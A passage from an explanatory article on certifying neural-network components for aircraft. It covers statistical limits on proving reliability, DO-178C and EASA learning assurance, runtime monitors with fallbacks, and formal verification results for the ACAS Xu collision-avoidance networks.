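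Another idea is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, and they run once a second, two will fail together about once in 100 million hours. But if they tend to fail on the same inputs, the chance of failure could be as high as 1 in 100 per hour. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so separate teams tend to fail on the same ones. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as long as testing the whole system.

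Littlewood and Strigini also argued that, for an observer with no other information, a system that has run for $t$ hours without failing has an even chance of running for another $t$. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours, it must therefore first run for a billion hours without failing, unless the observer already had strong reasons for confidence. A developer's track record is one possible reason, but it adds only limited confidence. After $n$ successful projects out of $n$, the estimated chance that the next one succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, so ten successes still leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next project fails.

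Faster computers now let simulators run far more tests than in 1993. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that this has moved the limits, but point out that the doubt then shifts to the simulator and the program that checks the answers. They also deny the common claim that they set a fixed limit for all software. What can be shown depends on the system and the evidence. For systems beyond the limit, they advised keeping them out of use, deploying them while openly admitting that confidence in them is limited, or setting a less strict requirement and treating that as a political decision about acceptable risk.

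### Why aviation also assures the development process

In aviation, by contrast, the FAA accepts in its circular that complex systems have too many possible states to test exhaustively. Manufacturers may instead use "development assurance", a disciplined process for finding and removing mistakes in the requirements, design and code. The FAA expects more evidence of this process when the possible failure is more severe.

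Level A therefore does not mean that a program's failure rate has been measured at $10^{-9}$. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", according to the passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. In practice, the numerical limit applies to random hardware failures, while software gets an assurance level.

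Littlewood and Strigini have criticised this reasoning for decades. In their paraphrase, the industry demands a tiny failure probability, finds that it cannot prove the requirement is met, and adopts "some other, insufficient method of certification". They object to the lack of data on how well good development practice works, not to the practice itself. In their view, good practice is evidence that a program may have no relevant faults, which is different from evidence of a particular failure rate.

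The best reply is the safety record. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) repeats a finding that no commercial aircraft is known to have crashed because software certified under DO-178 failed. The source for that finding dates from 2011, before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were dangerous. The record suggests the DO-178 process is very good at making code match its requirements. This is less reassuring for the landing aid, because nobody wrote down requirements for what a runway looks like.

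### A proposal to certify AI by sampling

Levy and Perl want regulators to certify AI by its measured failure rate. They argue that laws such as the EU's AI Act require risky systems to be safe without stating an acceptable failure rate or a way to check it. Under their proposal, an authority would publicly set a maximum failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer would then test a sample of those inputs and calculate an upper bound on the true failure rate. The system would pass only if the bound was below the maximum.

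One advantage of this approach is that an outside laboratory could repeat the test after every update, because it doesn't require access to the network's parameters. A failed repeat would invalidate the certificate. Another advantage is that the authority would have to state how much risk it accepts.

The measurement relies on two existing tools. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) estimates how likely a small random change to an input is to make a network misclassify it. It runs many slightly altered copies of one image, such as copies with added noise, through the network and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the tool uses the curve to calculate how often confidence in a wrong answer would cross a chosen threshold. If they do not, it tries to transform them until they do. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi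 and Katz, 2023) repeats this for many images of one category, averages the results and calculates a margin of error.

Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact answer on very small networks, where a slower method can calculate it. But when the target probability is tiny, the estimate relies heavily on the assumption that the data follow a bell curve. A threshold six standard deviations from the average corresponds to a probability of about $10^{-9}$, and the tool could report that figure after 1,000 copies. A sample of 1,000 seldom contains anything beyond about three and a half standard deviations, so it cannot show whether the curve still holds at six. Butler and Finelli warned against this kind of extrapolation.

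Published results are far from aviation's limits. Levy and colleagues tested a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories, using 100 images per category. Between 99.52% and 99.91% of the random changes left its confidence nearly unchanged, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. The tool also skips any image that the network got wrong, and this network misclassified 6.3% of its ordinary test images. The tool could not yet score the landing aid, because it handles only networks that choose a category, and the aid outputs a position.

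The margin of error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample's average is likely to be from the true average. With $n$ independent samples and 99% confidence, the margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 100}{2n}}$$

For a million inputs, this margin is about 0.0015, or 1 in 660. A margin of $10^{-9}$ would need about $2.3\times10^{18}$ inputs, which would take about 73,000 years at a million inputs per second. Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound for rare events, and the method used above for failure-free hours gives a tighter one. If a million independent inputs produced no errors, we could conclude, also at 99% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1 in 217,000.

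These are rates per input, while aviation's limits are per flight hour. An aid that processes ten images a second processes 36,000 an hour. If one bad image could cause a crash, and errors were independent, a limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour would mean less than $3\times10^{-14}$ per image. Levy and Perl skip this conversion in their main example, an emergency braking system for cars, and compare a limit of $10^{-9}$ per operating hour directly with a probability per altered image. The example reports no measured failure rate, and they leave a full trial on a real system to future work.

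A developer could avoid the conversion by treating each simulated approach as one test. A million approaches without a dangerous error would be good evidence for a major failure condition, but a catastrophic one would require roughly a thousand times as many, or more. Sampling therefore suits components whose failure is tolerable or that have an independent backup, but it cannot by itself justify landing in fog.

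Even these figures assume that future inputs resemble the test inputs. Suppose that one approach in a million is to a runway with a misleading ploughed strip, and that the test included no such runway. If the network gets half of these approaches wrong, that alone causes one dangerous error in 2 million approaches, at least a hundred times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure condition on flights of up to five hours. More samples from the original collection would never reveal the problem. Levy and Perl accept that their certificate is void outside the tested range, and propose a runtime monitor to detect when a system has left it. Littlewood and Strigini gave the same warning about ordinary software in 1993, when nobody could use a program's reliability in one setting to predict its reliability in another.

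### Severity and probability for a general-purpose model

The landing aid has one function, so engineers can list what goes wrong when it fails. A general-purpose language model might write a birthday poem, check a drug dose or control industrial equipment, so the same mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point, can be trivial in one task and fatal in another. If the developer grades the model by its worst conceivable use, everything it does needs the strictest level, but grading it by typical use overlooks the dangerous cases.

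Probability is just as difficult. It needs a unit, and the choice matters because at a billion conversations a day, a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per conversation means about one failure every day. It also needs a stable mix of inputs, but users keep finding new tasks, and some deliberately look for requests that make the model misbehave. Stanovsky and colleagues (2025), cited by Levy and Perl, found that minor formatting changes made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests in 5–20% of cases. When testers add random typing errors to text, the scores that RoMA measures often do not follow a bell curve, and its formal guarantee then no longer holds. Even so, its estimates in one comparison were within 0.2 percentage points of the truth.

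There is also no accident record from which to derive a limit, as the British authority did for Concorde. Levy and Perl want the limit set through public deliberation. That could produce a number, but it would not determine which inputs testers should sample.

Aviation has faced a smaller version of this problem. The FAA exempts some evacuation equipment, such as emergency lighting, from its probability limits because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate their likelihood. It requires specific design features or reliability tests instead. Regulators could do the same for a general-purpose model, for example by requiring it to run without access to certain equipment.

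The other option is to certify one use at a time. If a hospital uses a model only to flag overdoses in prescriptions, engineers can name the failure condition (a missed overdose), grade its severity and set a limit on how often it can happen. If the model then caught all 30,000 overdoses in a test, the result would show, at 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000. The result would hold for that version of the model and for prescriptions like the ones in the test.

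## Producing evidence for a component that learns from data

No practical test can show that a failure is as rare as one in a billion, so aviation regulators also examine how a manufacturer developed its software. DO-178C divides this examination into objectives, each requiring evidence such as a reviewed requirement or a test result. Higher assurance levels have more objectives. For some objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it, which DO-178C calls independence.

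| Assurance level | Objectives | Objectives with independence | What the tests must cover in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Every condition, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | 69 | 18 | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| C | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

Level A has only two more objectives than level B. The main differences are the amount of independent checking and the stricter coverage.

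### Tracing and testing ordinary code

The landing aid needs some ordinary software, for example to switch the distance display on and off. Its engineers might start from the requirement that pilots never see a distance when the runway is out of view. They refine this until it is exact enough to program: show the distance only if the camera works and the software has found either both runway edges or the painted markings at the start of the runway. Reviewers then trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement that justifies it.

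The engineers write tests from the requirements, since tests written from faulty code would probably repeat its faults. They then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests ran. Code that never ran points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for.

Level A uses the strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). For each condition in a decision, a pair of tests must show that the condition can change the outcome by itself. If $p$ means that the camera works, $q$ that the software has found the edges and $r$ that it has found the markings, the rule for showing a distance is $p\land(q\lor r)$, or "$p$, and at least one of $q$ and $r$". Four tests are enough:

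| Test | Camera works | Edges found | Markings found | Show distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the camera, tests 1 and 3 only in the edges, and tests 3 and 4 only in the markings. The outcome changes within each pair. A decision with $n$ conditions usually needs about $n+1$ tests, so ten conditions take about 11 tests instead of the 1,024 required to cover every combination.

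Suppose the programmer reversed the check on the markings, so that the code treats missing markings as found. The faulty code passes tests 1 and 2, which produce both outcomes and so give enough coverage for level B. It fails test 3 because it shows a distance when no runway is in view.

However, full coverage does not show that the code implements every requirement. If the programmer forgot the markings, the code would contain only two conditions, and tests 1 to 3 would cover it completely without finding a fault. Only test 4 would expose the omission, and engineers would think of that test only because the requirement mentions markings.

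### Why full coverage means little for a neural network

A neural network consists of many small units called neurons. A common type multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and replaces any negative total with zero:

$$h=\max(0,\;w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_nx_n+b)$$

The program repeats this calculation for every neuron with different weights. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. The program runs the same lines of code for a picture of a ploughed runway as for a picture of a dry one.

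Such a test covers little of what even a tiny network can do. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, which engineers at GE wrote with FAA sponsorship, uses a network with 128 inputs and 32 neurons between the inputs and the outputs. If each of those neurons works as described above, its output is either zero or positive, which gives $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, possible patterns across the 32 neurons. The network applies a different formula to the image for each pattern. Many of the patterns may never occur, but one image tests only one of them.

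More fundamentally, the requirement behind test 4 has no equivalent inside the network. In ordinary development, a designer derives each lower-level requirement from the one above it and can explain the link. According to the FAA's roadmap, learning breaks those links because the lowest-level requirements are the trained algorithm itself. Engineers can still show that the program multiplies and adds correctly, but this does not show that the weights describe a runway.

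In April 2021, SAE International and EUROCAE published a *Statement of Concerns* that compared existing aviation standards with how developers build machine learning systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, summarise it as finding that traditional development assurance is not sufficient by itself. Gaps in the training data can cause unintended behaviour that conventional tests are poor at finding and that designers may be unable to explain. A neural network also brings statistical uncertainty into an aircraft whose other systems rely on predictable inputs. The FAA and EASA endorsed the concerns.

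### EASA's learning assurance, applied to the landing aid

EASA's approach is learning assurance, a planned set of activities for finding and correcting errors in the learning process. The resulting evidence must show that the component meets its requirements, works on new inputs and tolerates disturbances. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements descending to code on the left and tests ascending on the right. EASA adds a second V for data and training, making a W.

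The work starts with the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the component is meant to work. For the landing aid, these would include light, weather, the runway's surface, width and slope, and the camera's distance from the runway. Five kinds of light, six of weather, four surfaces, ten distance bands, five widths and three slopes already give 18,000 combinations. The domain must also include anything else that changes the image, such as dirt on the lens. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes a method for defining the domain because developers had no further guidance on how to do it. An omission here is serious because the later steps all measure the data and the network against the stated domain.

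#### Data

The team next writes requirements for its data, such as how accurate the labels must be. An error of a single pixel affects the landing aid's distance estimate, so runway edges marked by hand to the nearest few pixels are not accurate enough for training. EASA expects the team to verify the data against these requirements, keep separate sets for training, validation and testing, and document the path from raw images to the finished model.

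The data must be complete, meaning that they cover the whole domain, and representative, meaning that they contain conditions in the same proportions as real service. These aims can conflict. If one approach in a million is to a misleadingly ploughed runway, a representative collection of 180,000 approaches will probably include none. The team can add thousands of these runways, but the average error over the collection then no longer estimates the error rate in service. To correct the estimate, the team has to weight each condition by how often it occurs in service, and that frequency may be unknown for misleadingly ploughed runways.

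The GE engineers used a public data set that is large but narrow. It has 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images, all from a flight simulator, with one model of Cessna on one runway in Washington state. The images cover mornings, afternoons, nights and overcast skies. Even a strong result on them provides no direct evidence of how a network would perform at another airport.

The GE engineers also argue that the people who qualify a network should use different data from the people who develop it. A development team that has seen the final test can tune the network to pass it, even unintentionally. Dividing one collection at random separates the data only weakly. The simulated camera took one picture per second, and neighbouring pictures look so alike that a network could do well on one by effectively memorising the other.

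#### Training and generalisation

EASA separates training, which happens on the ground, from the fixed model that runs on the aircraft. It prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training software and to get most of their evidence from the fixed model. Applicants who want credit for the claim that the training software reliably produces a good model have to qualify that software.

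That model has to generalise, which means performing adequately on inputs it has never seen. Aviation Today (2021) quoted EASA's view that guaranteeing this was "the main challenge". EASA's objective LM-04 calls for a measurable limit on how much worse the model might perform in service than in development.

Learning theory offers such limits. Suppose an output counts as an error when it falls outside a set tolerance. If training could produce any of $M$ different networks, and the $N$ training images are independent samples of the conditions in service, then with 99% confidence the error rate in service exceeds the one in training by no more than

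$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln M+\ln 100}{2N}}$$

The network in the GE report has roughly 2,290 adjustable values. If a computer stores each in 32 bits, $M$ is $2^{73{,}280}$, and the formula gives 0.38. A network that made no errors in training could still be wrong on 38% of new images. For a network with ten million values, the formula gives about 25, or 2,500%, which sets no useful limit because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

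A separate test set gives a much smaller margin, because the team fixes the network before testing it and $M$ is therefore 1. With the GE report's 26,396 test images, the margin would be about 0.9 percentage points. This calculation also uses Hoeffding's inequality and has the same weaknesses. Tighter limits exist for particular networks, but they also assume that the images match the conditions in service.

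EASA has relied on a European research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical methods. According to EASA, the project covered generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and the robustness of models. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that it investigated ways to demonstrate the limits that LM-04 requires and assessed whether tools for verifying networks were feasible. EASA planned to use the results to complete its list of acceptable methods. Some of the same problems were still open in July 2026, when the GE engineers asked how to test whether a data set is representative and how to calculate a network's failure probability as engineers do for a sensor.

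Their results show why applicants should report performance by condition. The table gives the average squared error for five versions of the network (lower is better).

| Trained on | Tested in the afternoon | In the morning | Under overcast skies | At night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Morning | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Overcast | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 71.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
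| All four | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

A network trained only on morning images did well in any daylight but was about 45 times worse at night. Training on all four conditions helped a great deal, but the error at night was still four to six times the error in daylight. This version's average score over the whole test set is about 6.4, which hides the larger error at night. The scores also combine errors in position with errors in heading, so pilots could not use them to tell how far the aircraft might be from the centreline.

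#### Robustness

Robustness means that small disturbances, such as camera noise or a slight tilt, do not change the output much. EASA wants tests on independent data that include both ordinary and adverse conditions. The GE engineers tried to address robustness by requiring the training data to include every known, non-malicious variation that can affect the output. This is sensible practice, but it controls the network's training data rather than its output, and it leaves out variations nobody has thought of. The report explicitly does not assess the quality of this requirement.

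How the input is processed before it reaches the network can matter as much as the network itself. The GE network receives a picture of only 8 by 16 pixels, made by dividing a larger image into boxes and averaging the 16 brightest pixels in each. This probably helps with white paint on dark tarmac, but when there is snow on the ground, the brightest pixels could easily be snow.

#### Moving the network to the aircraft

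Developers normally train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a much smaller computer on the aircraft. The conversion can change the network's outputs. In an extreme case, storing the position of each runway edge in 8 bits across an image 2,560 pixels wide would round it to a multiple of 10 pixels, when the whole runway is only 30 pixels wide at 3,000 metres.

EASA therefore requires evidence that conversion has not made the model worse. Applicants also need to analyse any later change of hardware, because an earlier approval does not automatically carry over. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which presents a chip for running networks, lists predictability, traceability and proof that translation preserves the program's meaning among the requirements for use in avionics. The GE engineers would check the network against the qualification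 data after training and again on the aircraft's computer or a suitable substitute. They also require identical image processing during development, testing and flight.

#### Monitoring in service

Evidence collection continues after approval. EASA asks how operators will detect falling performance, changes in the input data and unexpected behaviour. After each flight, the landing aid's maker could compare the recorded distances with the aircraft's satellite position and examine the largest differences. This would reveal the ploughed strip after one approach, if someone had recorded the images.

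The maker could then retrain the network, but the time needed to assure each new version limits how often it can issue updates. Faster methods for assessing small changes would improve safety, because aircraft keep flying with the old network until the new one is assured.

### An argument from overarching properties

The GE report uses "overarching properties" instead of a list of objectives. The FAA and NASA have been considering this approach as another means of compliance for software that existing standards fit badly. A product is acceptable if the applicant can show that it has three properties. Intent means that the specified behaviour is what people want. Correctness means that the product does what the specification says under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that nothing in the product beyond the specification has an unacceptable effect. For each property, the applicant presents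 a claim, the premises that support it, and evidence for every premise.

GE's engineers had earlier tried this approach on a level D example, in which a failure would have minor consequences. For a level A example, they invented a system that steers an aircraft along the centre of the runway after touchdown. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, feed three separate perception units. Each unit has a filter that rejects unusual images and a network that estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. The flight management system combines the three results and instructs the autopilot.

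Innocuity was the hardest property to argue. In ordinary software, an engineer can find and remove a function that nobody asked for, but a network has no identifiable part for each function. The engineers instead required a list of every way the network could contribute to an accident, with a safeguard for each. They counted a wrong answer to a normal image as a failure condition, even though any network is expected to give some wrong answers. Another component must detect the errors that the network cannot detect itself. In their example, the flight management system announces a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

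This connects the network to actual hazards more directly than a general list of good practices does. But the argument is only as strong as its premises, and the engineers acknowledge that it is hard to prove the list of failures complete. The example safeguard also has gaps. If three similar networks all mistake a snowbank for the runway's edge, they will agree and no warning will appear. The main example requirement is that each unit must compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway, but it doesn't include a required accuracy. An applicant for a real certificate would have to set one and prove that the units meet it.

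### Europe's framework and the FAA's issue papers

EASA began with general guidance. It published its first AI roadmap in 2020, followed by concept papers that set out objectives such as LM-04. It uses them in early projects through conditions written for each applicant. The FAA started around 2022 and has mostly worked from individual products. The FAA and the applicant agree on a method and record it in an "issue paper" for that project.

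The best-documented American case is a tool from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose this function partly because the risk was low. A pilot can ignore a poor recommendation, so the tool is at level D. The company described the network, its operational design domain, its data and training, and its test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that set out how this evidence could show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the network had to meet the usual assurance requirements in full, even though it was only one part of a larger program.

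The regulator learns from a case like this what evidence is useful before it writes a general rule, but the next company has little guidance. The FAA says that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to bringing products to market. Under Europe's approach, applicants learn earlier what they will need, but the objectives may prove impractical, and rewriting a framework takes longer than rewriting one issue paper. A manufacturer that sells in both markets may have to produce its evidence twice.

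Both regulators are helping to develop a common standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft for networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. The draft would connect EASA's learning assurance to the existing standards for aircraft systems, software and electronic hardware. The FAA has objected that it concentrates on the development process instead of the finished product. The FAA wants applicants to measure the deployed network's accuracy, expected error, statistical confidence and sensitivity to small changes in input. It also wants them to measure how the network behaves outside the intended conditions and how complete its data is.

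The FAA has a point, because a team can follow every step and still produce a poor network from a poor data set. But measurements of the product cover only a sample of cases, and nobody can interpret them without knowing how the team chose its data. Regulators will probably need evidence about both the process and the product, as they do for ordinary software.

#### Industry's case against new rules

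The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* argues that regulators should add rules only where existing ones leave genuine gaps. The association, which represents American manufacturers, wants regulators to judge the safety of the whole system rather than the model inside it. It says two systems that do the same job with the same risk should face the same requirements, whether or not one of them uses machine learning, and that bias and discrimination should be left to other authorities. The association expects current certification to be largely suitable for networks that stay fixed after training, and warns that a region that regulates too quickly on its own could make international agreement harder.

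This argument is strong on the law. A rule that a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable applies equally well to a network, and the FAA expects in its roadmap that its existing regulations will be adequate for fixed networks. The argument is weaker on the methods for showing compliance. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assurance "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report from the FAA's research programme, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. The same safety requirement can justify different evidence for different components, just as a bolt and a computer program already need different tests. The association accepts industry standards for this purpose, so its disagreement is with regulators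 who write the details into their own rules.

### Where the rules stand

Under Article 108 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it adopts certain rules under civil aviation law. Aviation therefore gets its own version of those requirements. An amending law, which according to ERTICO took effect on July 27, 2026, changed the aviation provisions only slightly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes the change as a technical correction.

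EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or work with them. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* calls it the first comprehensive attempt at a framework for AI across all aviation sectors. The comment period closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace had earlier reported that the second proposal was due in 2026.

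EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June and took comments until August 12. It adds advanced automation, in which a person may be remote or absent, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score instead of from correct answers. Reinforcement learning makes several of the steps above harder. Situations often have no labelled answer, and the program's actions determine which situations it encounters next, so a fixed collection of test images cannot represent them.

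The joint standard, ED-324, is late. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of December 31, 2026, and a working group meeting on December 7. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

### What blocks the highest levels

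With the Collins tool, a neural network went through an agreed means of compliance at level D. Researchers have gone one level higher in demonstrations. A 2023 conference paper, cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), described its runway-sign reader as "a DAL C certifiable machine learning system", meaning one suited to level C. "Certifiable" is the developers' description and does not mean that a regulator has certified the system. The GE system is only assumed to be at level A.

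Policy and technical difficulty both currently rule out learned components at levels A and B. EASA has said that it will initially accept none at either level, and the first issue of ED-324 will stop at level C because the committee could not agree on guidance for anything higher. Simulated flights can test a network against the limit for level C if the simulator is realistic, but not against the limit for level A. Ordinary software makes up for this with requirements that people can trace to individual lines of code, but a network has no equivalent. More objectives of the same kind would not supply the missing evidence, which is an explanation of why the weights will give the right answer on an image that nobody has tried.

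A manufacturer could reasonably seek approval now for the landing aid as a level D display that pilots use in clear weather. Using it to guide an aircraft to the ground in fog would require a design in which the network can be wrong without causing a crash.

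## Limiting and backing up a component that cannot be fully assured

An aircraft can safely use a component that is sometimes wrong if something else catches its errors in time. Engineers call this runtime assurance. They surround the unproven component with conventional, certifiable parts that take control when it leads the aircraft towards danger. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to a 1998 proposal called the simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller protects a complex one.

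Some aircraft already work this way. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex flight controller alongside a simpler one, based on the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground, using a single preset manoeuvre as its backup: a roll followed by a pull-up.

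### Monitor, switch and fallback

The main standard is ASTM International's F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assurance during design. ASTM developed it mainly for drones but expects some of it to suit crewed aircraft. The table lists its five parts and illustrates how each might work for a landing aid in fog.

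| Part | Job | In the landing aid |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the main work without full assurance | The network that finds the runway |
| Input manager | Checks data before the trusted parts use it | Rejects satellite positions that jump suddenly |
| Safety monitor | Detects dangerous behaviour and chooses a response | Checks that the aircraft is inside a corridor around the correct approach path |
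| Switch | Connects the chosen source of commands | Disconnects the aid from the autopilot |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe | Climbs away from the runway |

This monitor needs no information about how the network works, because it observes the aircraft. F3269 also allows a monitor to check the complex function's output directly.

The monitor has to act early enough for the fallback to work. If the aircraft is sinking at 4 metres per second and needs 5 seconds to start climbing, it loses up to 20 metres, so the monitor has to trigger well above that height. But a very cautious monitor raises more false alarms, and each one burns extra fuel and sends an airliner back into the traffic around the airport. If the monitor raises a false alarm on one approach in 1,000, and the network makes a dangerous error on one in 10,000, about ten out of eleven alarms are false.

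Under F3269, the manufacturer first works out which assurance level the complex function would need by itself. The monitor, switch and fallback must meet that level, which is A for landing in fog. The network can have less assurance because the other parts limit the harm it can do. This is worthwhile if the monitor is simple, since reviewers can check code that compares two positions line by line. ASTM also expects that manufacturers can upgrade the complex function with few changes to the certification, which would help because learning assurance makes updates slow.

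One of the standard's examples, contributed by an FAA software specialist, is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a conventional recovery function takes over. The pilot can also disconnect the autopilot.

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) calls for assurance that no failure of the AI can make the monitor fail. Nagarajan and colleagues add that the complex function may operate only where a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a fallback can keep the aircraft safe. For example, if a runway lies in a narrow valley where an aircraft climbing straight ahead would hit a mountain, the designers have to provide another escape route or prohibit use of the function there.

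### Errors that also blind the monitor

Suppose the network makes a dangerous error on one approach in 10,000, and the monitor misses one error in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the chance of an uncaught error on an approach is

$$10^{-4}\times10^{-3}=10^{-7}$$

Now suppose that 5% of the network's errors have a cause that also blinds the monitor. The chance becomes

$$10^{-4}\times\left(0.05+0.95\times10^{-3}\right)\approx5\times10^{-6}$$

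This is about 50 times worse, and a monitor that caught all the other errors would barely improve it. For one-hour flights, even the better result is 100 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

The ploughed runway shows how the aid and its monitor could fail from the same cause. A monitor that measured the runway's edges with the same camera would probably also mistake the edges of the cleared strip for the runway's edges. Snow would not affect a monitor that used satellite navigation and the runway's stored coordinates, but that monitor could still share a database with the aid. The aid uses the runway's stored width to calculate distance, so if someone had entered the wrong runway's data, both could be wrong.

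*GURU* (2026), which proposes a similar architecture for teams of AI agents, cites experience from nuclear plants. The main common-cause concern with digital controls there is a software fault shared by identical copies, and the established defence is to use different designs. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of a program showed that different designs help less than one might hope. A different kind of sensor is probably a better defence than a second network trained on similar pictures.

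Measuring how often the network and the monitor fail together is also very hard. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000 of the network's errors, engineers would need to see it catch about 3,000 errors in a row. At one error per 10,000 approaches, that takes 30 million approaches, as many as they would need to demonstrate a failure rate of $10^{-7}$ per approach by testing the whole system directly. Engineers could feed the monitor 3,000 invented errors in an afternoon, but snow wouldn't have caused those errors, so the test wouldn't show whether snow also misleads the monitor. Engineers therefore have to argue for independence mostly from the design.

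### What formal verification proved about ACAS Xu

Some networks are small enough for mathematicians to prove things about how they behave. The best-known examples come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second, it takes seven values, including the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder") and both speeds, and uses tables to look up a score for each of five instructions: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. The tables take up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate them in less than 3 megabytes.

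*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program for formal verification, which proves that a property holds for every input in a range instead of testing a sample. Each of the 45 networks has 300 neurons whose output is either zero or positive, so there are $2^{300}$ possible patterns of zero and positive outputs. The program searches for an input that would violate the property, and considers a neuron's two cases separately only when it has to. If it rules out every case, the property holds.

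Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, with mixed results:

- The networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, under stated conditions. Two properties of this kind held for all 42 networks tested.
- "Clear of conflict" always gets a good enough score when the intruder is distant and much slower. This held for 41 networks, after about four and a half days of computing, and the search ran out of time on the other four.
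- After advising a weak left turn, with a large vertical separation, one particular network either repeats that advice or gives "clear of conflict". This was false. Reluplex found an input on which the network contradicted the table, and the developers planned to retrain it.

The program also used rounded arithmetic, which Katz and colleagues acknowledge does not fully guarantee its results.

A larger problem is that each property concerns a single output, while a collision depends on a series of them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, started from every possible near collision and worked backwards to see whether the networks could have led the aircraft there. Even under generous assumptions, such as perfect sensors, instant response to commands and an intruder that flies straight, their program usually found a near collision in less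 than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into it.

Bak and Tran could prove safety only for a version that rounds its inputs, and only at restricted speeds. One proof covered an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and another a single pair of speeds, 200 for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. Random simulation would probably have missed many of the failures, since batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters averaged 0.07 near collisions each when the two aircraft started at different heights.

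Average accuracy also hid a weakness in the networks. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the networks with the original tables. The networks matched the tables on 92% to 99% of the states that need no manoeuvre, but on only 57% to 70% of those that need one. They also checked the ten properties on the tables themselves and found that four were false for at least one table. In those situations, either the tables or the properties are wrong, and no proof about a network can show which is wrong.

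### Storing the network's mistakes

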